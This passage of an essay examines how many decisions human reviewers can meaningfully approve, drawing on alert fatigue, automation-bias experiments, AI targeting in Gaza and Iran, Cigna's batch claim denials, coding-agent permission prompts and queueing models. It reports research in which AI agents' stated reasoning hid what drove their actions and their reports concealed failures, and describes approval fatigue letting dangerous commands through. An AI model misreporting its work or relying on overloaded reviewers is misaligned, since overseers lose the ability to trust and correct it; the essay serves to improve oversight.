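The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. This is weaker evidence against a workload effect than it seems, because a yearly total partly reflects who works part-time and is a poor measure of how rushed a given day was.

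Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people simply get used to an alert. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination was accepted less often after an early peak, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. An earlier study they cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial.

They favor the explanation that many uninformative alerts, combined with complex work, make it hard to pick out the alerts that matter. They add that people may respond to a warning about as often as it proves useful, which would fit a threshold that moves with the base rate. But they compared clinicians with one another instead of changing what each one saw. Many overrides are also medically correct, so the falling acceptance rate does not show how many dangerous prescriptions got through.

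Newer reviews support the same conclusion, with similar weaknesses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4.

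One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them. Asking approvers whether they feel overwhelmed could be falsely reassuring for the same reason.

### What filtering does to capacity

The obvious remedy is to send reviewers fewer harmless cases. Pharmacists' override rate at one hospital fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts, according to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite. Airports can apply the same idea, and Scurich (2022) discusses using signal detection theory to select low-risk passengers.

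A filter can raise or lower the reviewer's hit rate, depending on what it removes. The table starts with 1,000 submissions, ten of them bad, and uses the reviewer from the earlier examples, who catches 70% of the bad ones at that base rate. The figures apply if the reviewer's sensitivity stays the same and the threshold moves to the best level for each new base rate.

| Filter | Left to review | Bad ones among them | Reviewer's hit rate | Bad decisions that take effect |
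|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 70% | 3.0 |
| Approves 800 good decisions | 200 | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Approves 797 good decisions and 3 bad ones | 200 | 7 | 87% | 3.9 |
| Blocks 8 bad decisions | 992 | 2 | 41% | 1.2 |

Automatically approving safe submissions helps by leaving the reviewer a fifth as many decisions and raising the share of bad ones from 1% to 5%. The reviewer could also spend five times as long on each decision, which should raise sensitivity and improve on the 90%.

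But if the filter lets three of the ten bad decisions through, more of them take effect than with no filter. A hit rate measured only on the decisions that reach the reviewer would not show this, because the reviewer catches a much larger share of those than before. In this example, the filter stops improving safety once it wrongly approves more than about two of the ten, though it still saves a great deal of time.

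When an automated check blocks bad submissions, fewer bad decisions take effect overall, but the reviewer still has nearly 1,000 submissions to read and now catches fewer than half of the bad ones that remain. The real share could be even lower, because the check will probably block the obvious faults and leave the subtle ones.

If the quality floor is a hit rate of 70%, a reviewer behind such a check may have no capacity at all. Reducing the daily load may not raise the hit rate enough, because the low base rate keeps the reviewer's threshold for refusing high even when there is plenty of time. The organisation could lower the threshold by making it easier for the reviewer to refuse, or define the floor by how many bad decisions get through both checks.

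Filters that use a simple cut-off, such as the amount of money involved, can remove cases that matter. US banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and some in the industry want higher thresholds. According to a Treasury analysis that GAO reports, doubling the $5,000 threshold would have reduced the number of suspicious activity reports in 2018 by 21%. The lost reports would all have concerned transactions that a bank had already found suspicious.

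## What the reviewer is shown: case files, summaries and machine recommendations

More time improves a review only if the reviewer can see evidence that could change the answer. Suppose an AI agent asks for approval to pay a new supplier, and the bank account on the invoice belongs to a thief. If the reviewer sees only the invoice and a payment form copied from it, the two will match no matter how long the reviewer compares them. With the signed contract, which lists the supplier's real account number, the reviewer could spot the fraud in a minute.

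What the reviewer sees therefore puts a ceiling on the hit rate. Leaving aside lucky refusals:

hit rate = share of faults visible in the material × share of visible faults that the reviewer notices

More time can raise only the share of visible faults that a reviewer catches. If 70% of faults are visible in the material shown, no reviewer can catch the required 80% at any pace, so the number of decisions a person can meaningfully review in a day is zero.

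### Files, summaries and bare recommendations

A reviewer might get the full file, a summary of it, or only a recommendation, such as "approve", with a confidence score. The table uses invented figures to show how each could affect a reviewer with 300 usable minutes a day.

| What the reviewer sees | Minutes per decision | Faults visible | Visible faults noticed | Hit rate | Decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
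| Full file | 25 | 95% | 85% | 81% | 12 |
| Summary | 6 | 70% | 90% | 63% | 50 |
| Bare recommendation | 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 300 |

With a floor of 80%, this reviewer can meaningfully review 12 decisions a day using full files and none using the other two. A manager who looked only at the last column would choose the bare recommendation.

Reviewers could catch more faults with a good summary than with the full file. A reviewer who skims, as many of Utah's judges apparently did with warrants, will miss a fault on page 140 of a file, but might notice it if a summary puts the odd clause at the top.

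It matters who writes the summary, because an agent that misread the contract when drafting a proposal will probably repeat the mistake when summarising it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures. It also describes users who took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

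A common compromise is to show a summary with the full file one click away. In the example above, suppose reviewers also read the file in a random quarter of cases. The average time rises to about 12 minutes, but the hit rate rises only from 63% to about 68%. They would have to open about 94% of the files to reach a hit rate of 80%. The compromise saves time only if the summary helps reviewers pick out the cases where the file matters.

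### Experiments with wrong recommendations

Reviewers need access to the evidence, but a recommendation can stop them from using it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms, giving them both the images and suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

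When wrong suggestions are rare, overall accuracy would hide this problem, so an organisation has to check the cases where the machine is wrong separately. The effect may be smaller for simple approvals than in the experiment, because grading on a scale takes finer judgement than approving or refusing.

Plenty of time doesn't seem to be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had trained in using AI had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. Doctors who received language model advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. They had more than 12 minutes a case, so they were not rushing like the Utah judges, and they could check the advice against the written cases.

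One popular remedy is to show the reviewer an explanation with each machine recommendation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians. Unaided, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered that by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with highlights on the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, the drop was 9.1 points, and the difference could easily be chance. In some cases the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the illness, and clinicians still followed the advice.

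Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve, along with an AI system's suggested answers. In hard mazes, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with an explanation they could check quickly. For an approver, a link to the contract clause that a summary relies on is probably more useful than a paragraph explaining the agent's confidence.

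When the reviewer sees the machine's recommendation also matters. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried several ways to make people think first, including asking for their own answer before showing the machine's. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than they did with ordinary explanations, but they liked these designs least. The designs also take longer, so a daily limit has to allow for the extra time.

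### Context and the choice of evidence

Some of the most useful material a reviewer sees may be information the machine never had. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the patient's clinical history, and with and without an AI system's predictions. The history improved their assessments, but the predictions did not on average, even though the AI was about as accurate as many of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own view, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image.

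This is the opposite of automation bias, so reviewers can also trust a machine's recommendations too little, which in approvals would mean more false alarms. The result suggests asking what a human approver knows or can find out that the software can't. If there is nothing, the approval may not add much, however long it takes.

When a reviewer can't read the source material, it helps to hear opposing arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked people to answer questions about a story they had not read. In one version, a single adviser quoted passages to support an answer that was wrong half the time, and the judges chose correctly 74% of the time. When two advisers argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose to 84%. Most approval requests are like the single adviser's argument, because the submitter chooses what to include. An organisation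 could attach the best case against each proposal, though the reviewer would need time to read both.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that early in the war they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male. Officers had no duty to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked that person. The same source, identified only as B. by Common Dreams, described verifying a target "for just a few seconds".

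What the officer checks matters here at least as much as how long the check takes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), +972 reported that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Some of the people wrongly identified had the same name as a Hamas member, and others had taken over a member's phone number. Checking whether the target is a man does not catch these errors when the person wrongly identified is a man. If 90 of 100 wrongly identified people are men, the officer can catch at most ten of the errors, whether the check takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

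The army replied that Lavender's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. In a statement quoted by The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. The army could have had this rule even if the practice was as B. describes it. The article also reports that an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye a year earlier that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

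The 20 seconds comes from an anonymous officer's recollection of their own work. Nobody has published timings for other officers or later months.

### One target every 86 seconds

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

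A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets is one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to set this beside the 20 seconds in Gaza, but the 86 seconds is the average interval between targets for the whole force. The time available to review each target is

review minutes per target = number of reviewers × review minutes per person ÷ number of targets reviewed

If ten people had shared the review of 1,000 targets and each worked for 300 minutes, each target would have had 3 minutes of review. With 100 people, it would have had 30. The interval of 86 seconds is the same in both cases, and the number of people who took part is not public.

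Much of the review also happened before the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list of fixed targets that the US had compiled over decades, with thousands of people gathering intelligence and military lawyers examining the results. Reviewers would then have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Several people may have checked the same target, in which case each would have had only part of the time available for it. The number of targets struck leaves out those that reviewers rejected, which also took time to review.

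The average interval over the first month was 3 minutes 19 seconds, more than twice the first day's average. The increase does not show that reviewers had become twice as careful.

*Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven and aimed to make 1,000 sound targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. It also reports that about 20 people using the software could match the output of a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. But the 1,000 was a goal, and the staffing comparison was a separate finding about efficiency. Neither measures how many bad targets the 20 people would have stopped.

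Time still seems to have been short in Iran. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing intelligence are "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He did not say how many minutes they have.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military.

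Evidence existed that could have saved the Iranian primary school from attack. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of US press reports, describes commercial satellite images from 2018 showing brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

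Repeated reviews are reassuring only if the reviewers might see different things. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of faults will together miss 4%. But if everyone works from the same outdated record, adding reviewers won't help catch a fault that the record doesn't show. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers who did not compare recent images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

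More time might have helped if reviewers had used it to search outside the file. Albergotti writes that an internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A review that includes outside sources takes longer than one limited to the file, so an organisation has to decide which kind of review it is timing.

Reviewers may also have believed that software was checking the intelligence for them. US officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, perhaps nobody was checking whether the information was current.

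Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which the Maven software correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The system may have improved since, and recognising an object is a different task from noticing that a barracks has become a school.

Accounts differ on how far AI contributed to the strike. Albergotti's sources said in March that the error was human and predated the war. Later reports, including one by Bloomberg summarised in Chennamkulath (2026), *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, say Pentagon investigators found outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in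 AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These findings are compatible, because an old human error in a database can get past reviewers who are hurried and trust the system that displays it.

The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and had not released the findings by 26 November. A UN mission has reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, outsiders cannot tell how long anyone spent on this target or whether the command carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind it.

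### Signing insurance denials in batches

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the treatment on a claim with the diagnosis and picked out combinations that Cigna did not cover. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

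At the reading speed of 238 words a minute used earlier for warrants, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. The doctors did not open the patients' files, so they saw little more than a recommendation to refuse. Their signatures confirmed the refusals, and a wrong refusal could leave a patient with a bill the insurer should have paid.

Cigna called the report misleading. The company said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody lost care, since the review came after treatment. This defence is somewhat persuasive if the rule involves no medical judgement, but then a doctor's signature adds nothing and the company could describe the refusals as automatic. If a claim does need medical judgement, the doctor has to see the patient's records.

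Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It also requires insurers' AI tools to take account of the patient's own medical history. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further on the review itself by requiring a medical director to review each such refusal individually, exercise independent judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

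Neither law sets a minimum review time, so doctors can spend less time on simple claims. But to prove a violation, a regulator will need evidence of what the doctor opened and read.

### Permission prompts from AI agents

Coding agents prompt for approval far more often than any of these systems. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and paid testers seldom refused even a clearly dangerous command. A prompt often shows one line of code, so the user may not know what a script will do without opening it, or why the agent is trying to run it at this point in a longer task.

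Users respond very differently to an agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and it usually arrives at the start, when the user still remembers what they asked for. That probably makes problems easier to spot. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans. A sound plan can also lead to a harmful command later. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

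Experience changes how people supervise. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user.)

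These figures fit *informed trust*, where people learn which tasks the agent does well, stop approving each step, and interrupt when they see a problem. They also fit inattention, since someone tired of clicking "approve" would turn the prompts off too. The rise in interruptions favours the first explanation, though experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

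Users who face prompt after prompt can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They warn that the problem could reinforce itself, because developers may train later models on users' responses, and careless approvals would then count as evidence that the agent had behaved well.

Informed trust and inattention can both produce a high approval rate, but other behaviour can distinguish them. People with informed trust should take longer over a command that could delete data or send it outside the company than over one that lists the files in a folder, while inattentive people will take about the same time over both. Seeded cases, in which a dangerous command is planted deliberately, test attention more directly. Among Anthropic's testers, 86% approved the dangerous command, while ordinary users approve 97% of all prompts. The groups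 differ, and the testers had nothing at stake, but the gap should be much larger if people were reading carefully.

Approving something without reading it is not a review, even when trust is well founded. A user who has watched an agent run 5,000 harmless commands has good reason to remove the approval prompt, but not to count each click as a human check. That record is also weak evidence about a rare command of a kind the user has never seen.

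### Figures that measure pace and figures that measure quality

To estimate capacity, an organisation needs a hit rate and the time spent on each decision to achieve it, both measured on the material its reviewers will see. None of the figures from war, insurance or coding includes both.

| Figure | What it measures | What a capacity estimate still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds per target in Gaza | One officer's account of their own pace | Timings for other officers, and the share of wrong targets they stopped |
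| 86 seconds per target in Iran | Interval between strikes for the whole force | Number of reviewers, minutes each spent, and targets rejected |
| 1,000 decisions an hour for an army corps | A goal for output | A measured pace and hit rate |
| 1.2 seconds per refusal at Cigna | Average time per signature | The share of wrong refusals that doctors caught |
| 97% of prompts approved in Claude Code | Approval rate | The share of bad commands, and how many users stopped |
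| 13.6% of dangerous commands refused | Hit rate in a test | Time per prompt, and results from users with something to lose |

Nobody can read a patient's records in the 1.2 seconds from the Cigna case or compare several intelligence sources in the 20 seconds from Gaza, so a capacity estimate based on either pace would be too high for any review that requires those steps. The Iran interval can't be used to rule out estimates this way, because it isn't the time that any person spent.

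The 13.6% figure is the most useful of the six because it shows that these testers did not achieve a reasonable hit rate with this form of prompt. Giving them fewer prompts a day might not fix that if each prompt still showed one line of code with no explanation of its effect. Similarly, some reviewers in the medical experiments missed a machine's errors despite having the evidence and several minutes for each case.

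A capacity measured with one kind of material doesn't necessarily apply to another. If reviewers can review 12 full files a day at a hit rate of 81% and their employer then replaces the files with summaries, the employer can't use the old result to determine how many summaries they can review a day, or whether they can meet the floor at all.

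## Queues, backlogs and the need for spare time

A reviewer with 300 usable minutes can finish 30 ten-minute cases in a day only if the next case is always ready. Requests don't arrive at ten-minute intervals, so the only way to avoid gaps is to keep a backlog. Filling every available minute therefore makes cases wait, and a long queue gives the reviewer a reason to hurry.

### Arrivals, service and utilisation

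The *arrival rate* is how many cases come in per hour. The *service rate* is how many cases one reviewer completes per hour while busy. Together they give a team's utilisation:

utilisation = arrival rate ÷ (number of reviewers × service rate)

Two reviewers who each need 10 minutes a case can complete 12 cases an hour between them. If 9 cases arrive an hour, utilisation is 75%.

Reviewers scheduled at exactly 100% utilisation can't keep up when arrivals vary. They lose time in quiet hours because they can't start on cases that nobody has submitted yet, and they have no spare time later to make up for it. The backlog from busy hours therefore never clears for good, and the average wait grows without limit.

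Above 100%, the backlog grows steadily. Naito tracks it in minutes of work:

backlog tomorrow = backlog today + new work − review time available (or zero, if that is negative)

If the two reviewers have 600 minutes between them each working day and 660 minutes of work arrive, the backlog after 20 working days is 1,200 minutes, or two full days of work for both. Naito proposes a cap on total review time, which would protect the reviewers from ever longer hours but would not stop this backlog from growing.

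### How long a case waits

The standard formula for several reviewers who share one queue is Erlang C, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026), a paper on computer networks, derives it in full. Write λ for the arrival rate, μ for the service rate, c for the number of reviewers and a for λ ÷ μ. The chance that a new case has to wait is

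P(wait) = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B)

where B = a^c ÷ (c! × (1 − utilisation)). The average time a case waits before a reviewer starts on it is

average wait = P(wait) ÷ (cμ − λ)

As the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) points out, this is the chance that everyone is busy divided by the spare capacity. For the two reviewers with 9 cases an hour:

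- a = 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5
- B = 1.5² ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 4.5
- P(wait) = 4.5 ÷ (1 + 1.5 + 4.5) = 0.64
- average wait = 0.64 ÷ (12 − 9) = 0.21 hours, or about 13 minutes

When 11 cases arrive each hour, the chance that a case has to wait rises to 0.88 and spare capacity falls from three cases an hour to one. The average wait therefore quadruples to about 53 minutes, while the reviewers complete 22% more cases.

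The table gives the average wait for reviewers who take 10 minutes a case.

| Utilisation | Cases per reviewer in 5 hours | Wait with one reviewer | Wait with two sharing a queue | Wait with ten sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 10 min | 3 min | under 1 min |
| 75% | 22.5 | 30 min | 13 min | 1 min |
| 83% | 25 | 50 min | 23 min | 3 min |
| 92% | 27.5 | 110 min | 53 min | 9 min |
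| 96% | 28.75 | 230 min | 113 min | 20 min |

Larger teams need proportionally less spare time because their members are less likely to all be busy at once. An organisation that gives each approver a private queue loses this advantage. When two approvers are at 75% utilisation, cases wait 30 minutes if each approver has their own queue, but only 13 minutes if either can take the next case.

Some cases also wait much longer than the average. When 9 cases arrive an hour, about 3% of them wait more than an hour for one of the two reviewers, and this rises to 32% when 11 arrive an hour.

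The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Waits would be roughly half as long if every review took exactly 10 minutes, and longer if agents submitted requests in bursts. The results are also long-run averages. At 92% utilisation, a queue that starts empty each morning would not reach its long-run average within five hours, so the 53-minute average wait applies mainly where unfinished cases carry over to the next day.

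### When a case can't wait

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses Erlang C to estimate how long AI agents' actions wait for human approval, then compares that wait with the time in which someone could still easily undo the action. If the wait is longer, a review that begins after the action has started comes too late to help.

Besanson proposes holding the action and treating it as refused if nobody decides in time. In the worked example, an agent must get approval for any purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system cancels the order after 10 minutes without a decision. Allowing the order instead would remove the human check when reviewers are busiest.

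A 10-minute limit is hard to meet. If our two reviewers handled these orders at 75% utilisation, 39% of them would still be unopened after 10 minutes, and at 92% utilisation, 74% would be. The real shares would be somewhat lower, because cancelled orders leave the queue. Even so, an organisation with this rule would refuse many sound orders, and its staff would soon want a longer limit or a quicker review.

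Besanson also argues that when a queue is saturated, using agents that anticipate the rules, and so send half as many requests, helps more than adding reviewers. In our example, the two are about equally effective. Halving the 11 requests an hour cuts the average wait from 53 minutes to just under 3, while hiring a third reviewer cuts it to just over 3. Reducing requests costs less than paying another reviewer, provided that the requests the agents leave out are ones nobody needed to see.

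*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes the same trade-off for questions. Two coding agents have paused and are waiting for the same person. One is building a sales report, and its question is which time zone defines a business day. If it could have found the answer in the company's files, its question delays the other agent unnecessarily.

### Speeding up under a backlog

Erlang C assumes a fixed service rate, but people can change how fast they work. If the two reviewers who receive 11 cases an hour spent 8 minutes on each instead of 10, the average wait would drop from 53 minutes to 9. Few other changes would shorten the queue as much with no visible drawback. Colleagues would notice the shorter queue at once but might not notice for months that the reviewers had stopped checking something.

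According to *What's in a Queue?* (2026), the most common finding in research on workload is that workers process jobs faster when the system is busier. They also pass more requests on to others when they can. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) found faster work under load in patient transport and in heart and chest surgery, two very different hospital services.

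The extra speed doesn't last. *Asymmetries of Service* (2024) reports that in both of those services, patients moved through faster as load rose but more slowly after a long period of high load. Emergency doctors saw more patients per hour as they took on more at once, but beyond a certain point they saw fewer. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that hospital staff eventually could no longer compensate for high occupancy by working harder, and patients stayed longer. A manager who relies on people to absorb every peak may therefore get less output as well as hastier work.

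*What's in a Queue?* notes that most of this research measured speed rather than quality. The length of a surgical patient's stay also depends on beds and discharge arrangements, so it is a rough guide to how carefully someone reads a file.

### Appeals courts under a surge

US appeals courts provide evidence from work that is more like approval. Their judges decide whether to overturn lower-court rulings, and they uphold the great majority, just as most reviewers approve most of what they see.

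After the attacks of September 2001, the US government sped up its handling of deportation cases, and tens of thousands of appeals followed. Two of the regional federal appeals courts received most of them, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, studied these courts' other work, particularly civil appeals on subjects such as copyright and civil rights. Both courts began to overturn a smaller share of rulings, while the rate in other appeals courts stayed fairly flat.

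One of the two, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, had been through something similar in the late 1990s. Five of its 13 judgeships fell vacant, and it overturned fewer rulings. The number rebounded when new judges arrived. A change in the law is unlikely to explain both the fall and the recovery within two years. The judges' politics doesn't explain them either, because the departures and the appointments both increased the share of judges appointed by Democrats.

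The data don't show whether the rulings that survived were wrong. Busy judges could have avoided some mistaken reversals, though it is hard to see why a heavier caseload would make them more accurate. Huang also cannot tell whether the judges changed or their clerks and staff lawyers did.

The evidence that overload reduces scrutiny is better than the evidence that adding judges restores it. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, reproduced Huang's pattern with the original court records but not with a second database, which leaves out many unpublished rulings. Howell also tested whether state appeals courts overturned rulings at a different rate after gaining judges, and found no clear effect. However, only four of the 24 courts had gained four or more judges at once, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

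### Models of an overloaded reviewer

Several models published in 2026 include such reactions. None of them involved measuring real reviewers, so each shows only what follows from its assumptions.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a team as a single reviewer and count the time it spends repairing errors that got past review:

human time per task = review time + chance that an error escapes × time to repair it

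In the main example, review takes 30 minutes per task, and 15% of tasks later come back for repairs that average about 2.3 hours. Including repairs, each task takes an average of 51 minutes. Someone with 300 minutes could review ten tasks, but fewer than six if they also do the repairs.

Doing the task by hand takes an hour in this example, so AI saves time on average. Yet tasks can wait longer with AI, because an occasional long repair delays everything behind it. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for work with AI. When the team is close to overload, the saving in average time matters more than the occasional long repair. At nine tasks every ten hours, the average wait is about five hours for manual work and three with AI.

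Bartolucci and Vivo then ask which AI drafts a sensible reviewer would check at all. Their answer is to check a draft only if

risk of an error > cost of the reviewer's time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

A minute of review delays more work when the queue is longer, so the level of risk that justifies a check rises. In one example, drafts became riskier on average, the queue lengthened, and this threshold rose from 11% to 33%. The reviewer in this model checks less when more drafts are bad, despite being neither tired nor careless. Serious harm from errors that get through would keep the threshold low, but only if the reviewer takes that harm into account.

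Wang and Rachev (2026) reach a similar result in *Operating Imperfect AI* for software that decides which cases to refer to people. The best policy refers fewer cases as the backlog grows. It refers more when the AI becomes less reliable, as long as the added risk outweighs the added congestion. They also find that, under any policy, if the cases that safety requires people to review arrive faster than people can review them, either the queue grows without end or some of those cases go unreviewed.

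In Wang and Rachev's model, reviewers always decide correctly, however long the queue, so the model leaves out the main danger of a backlog. Wang and Rachev also report that their policy cut costs by 55% in a simulation, but this figure is unreliable. Their five reviewers each handle 1.2 tasks a minute, which makes a total capacity of 6 tasks a minute, but they use 7.5.

According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation can slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds reviewers' capacity. Raising the referral threshold is not an option for reserved approvals, since a decision that skips approval because the queue is long is no longer reserved.

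### When more referrals let more danger through

In two other models, the reviewer gets worse as cases accumulate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that decides whether a person or an AI system should classify each image. It tracks how many images the person has already classified. In the model, the person's accuracy first rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one version with a session of 100 images, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks near 100% after five images, falls to 85% after about 38, and ends near 70%.

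FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods, which assume that people never tire. But the tests used simulated people who followed this same kind of curve and never recovered during a session. The experts who read mammograms in England and Norway showed no fall nearly as steep.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simpler curve for a person who approves a coding agent's actions:

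reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews so far − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

Here C is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before reliability starts to fall. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls to 50% by the 50th review and 20% by the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

Turan applied the curve to 125 agent actions, most of them hard to judge. Software gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and refers the rest to a reviewer. A dangerous action gets through when the software allows it or the reviewer misses it.

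| Reviews before reliability falls (C) | Share of actions referred at the safest setting | Danger let through at that setting | Danger let through if every action is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C at 25, referring 64% of actions to the reviewer lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, while referring every action lets through 57%. The extra referrals include harmless actions that use up the reviewer's reliable early reviews, so the reviewer is more likely to miss a dangerous action that arrives later.

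Turan assumed this curve and tested no people. The result depends heavily on how steep the curve is. If reliability fell by only about 5% over 100 reviews, as cancer detection did in Norway, each referral of a harmless decision would do very little damage, and referring everything would probably be the safest choice. The model also ignores how long each review takes and doesn't include breaks. It shows that sending more decisions to a person can make a system less safe, but an organisation can't use it to work out how many decisions are too many.

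None of the settings in the table would meet a requirement to catch at least 80% of bad decisions. At the best setting, the reviewer catches 78%, assuming they make no mistakes in the first 50 reviews.

### Supervising several things at once

Someone who supervises a group of agents also needs to know how many they can keep working at once. Researchers who study operators of unmanned vehicles call this number *fan-out*. In the form used by Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and colleagues, it is

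fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator spends on it each time. If an AI agent works for 30 minutes between approvals and each approval takes 10 minutes, one person can supervise four agents.

Four agents on that schedule send six requests an hour, or 30 in five hours. This matches the simple division and again requires 100% utilisation. It works only if the requests arrive exactly in turn, because when two arrive at once, one has to wait.

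Mary Cummings and colleagues therefore added waiting time to the formula:

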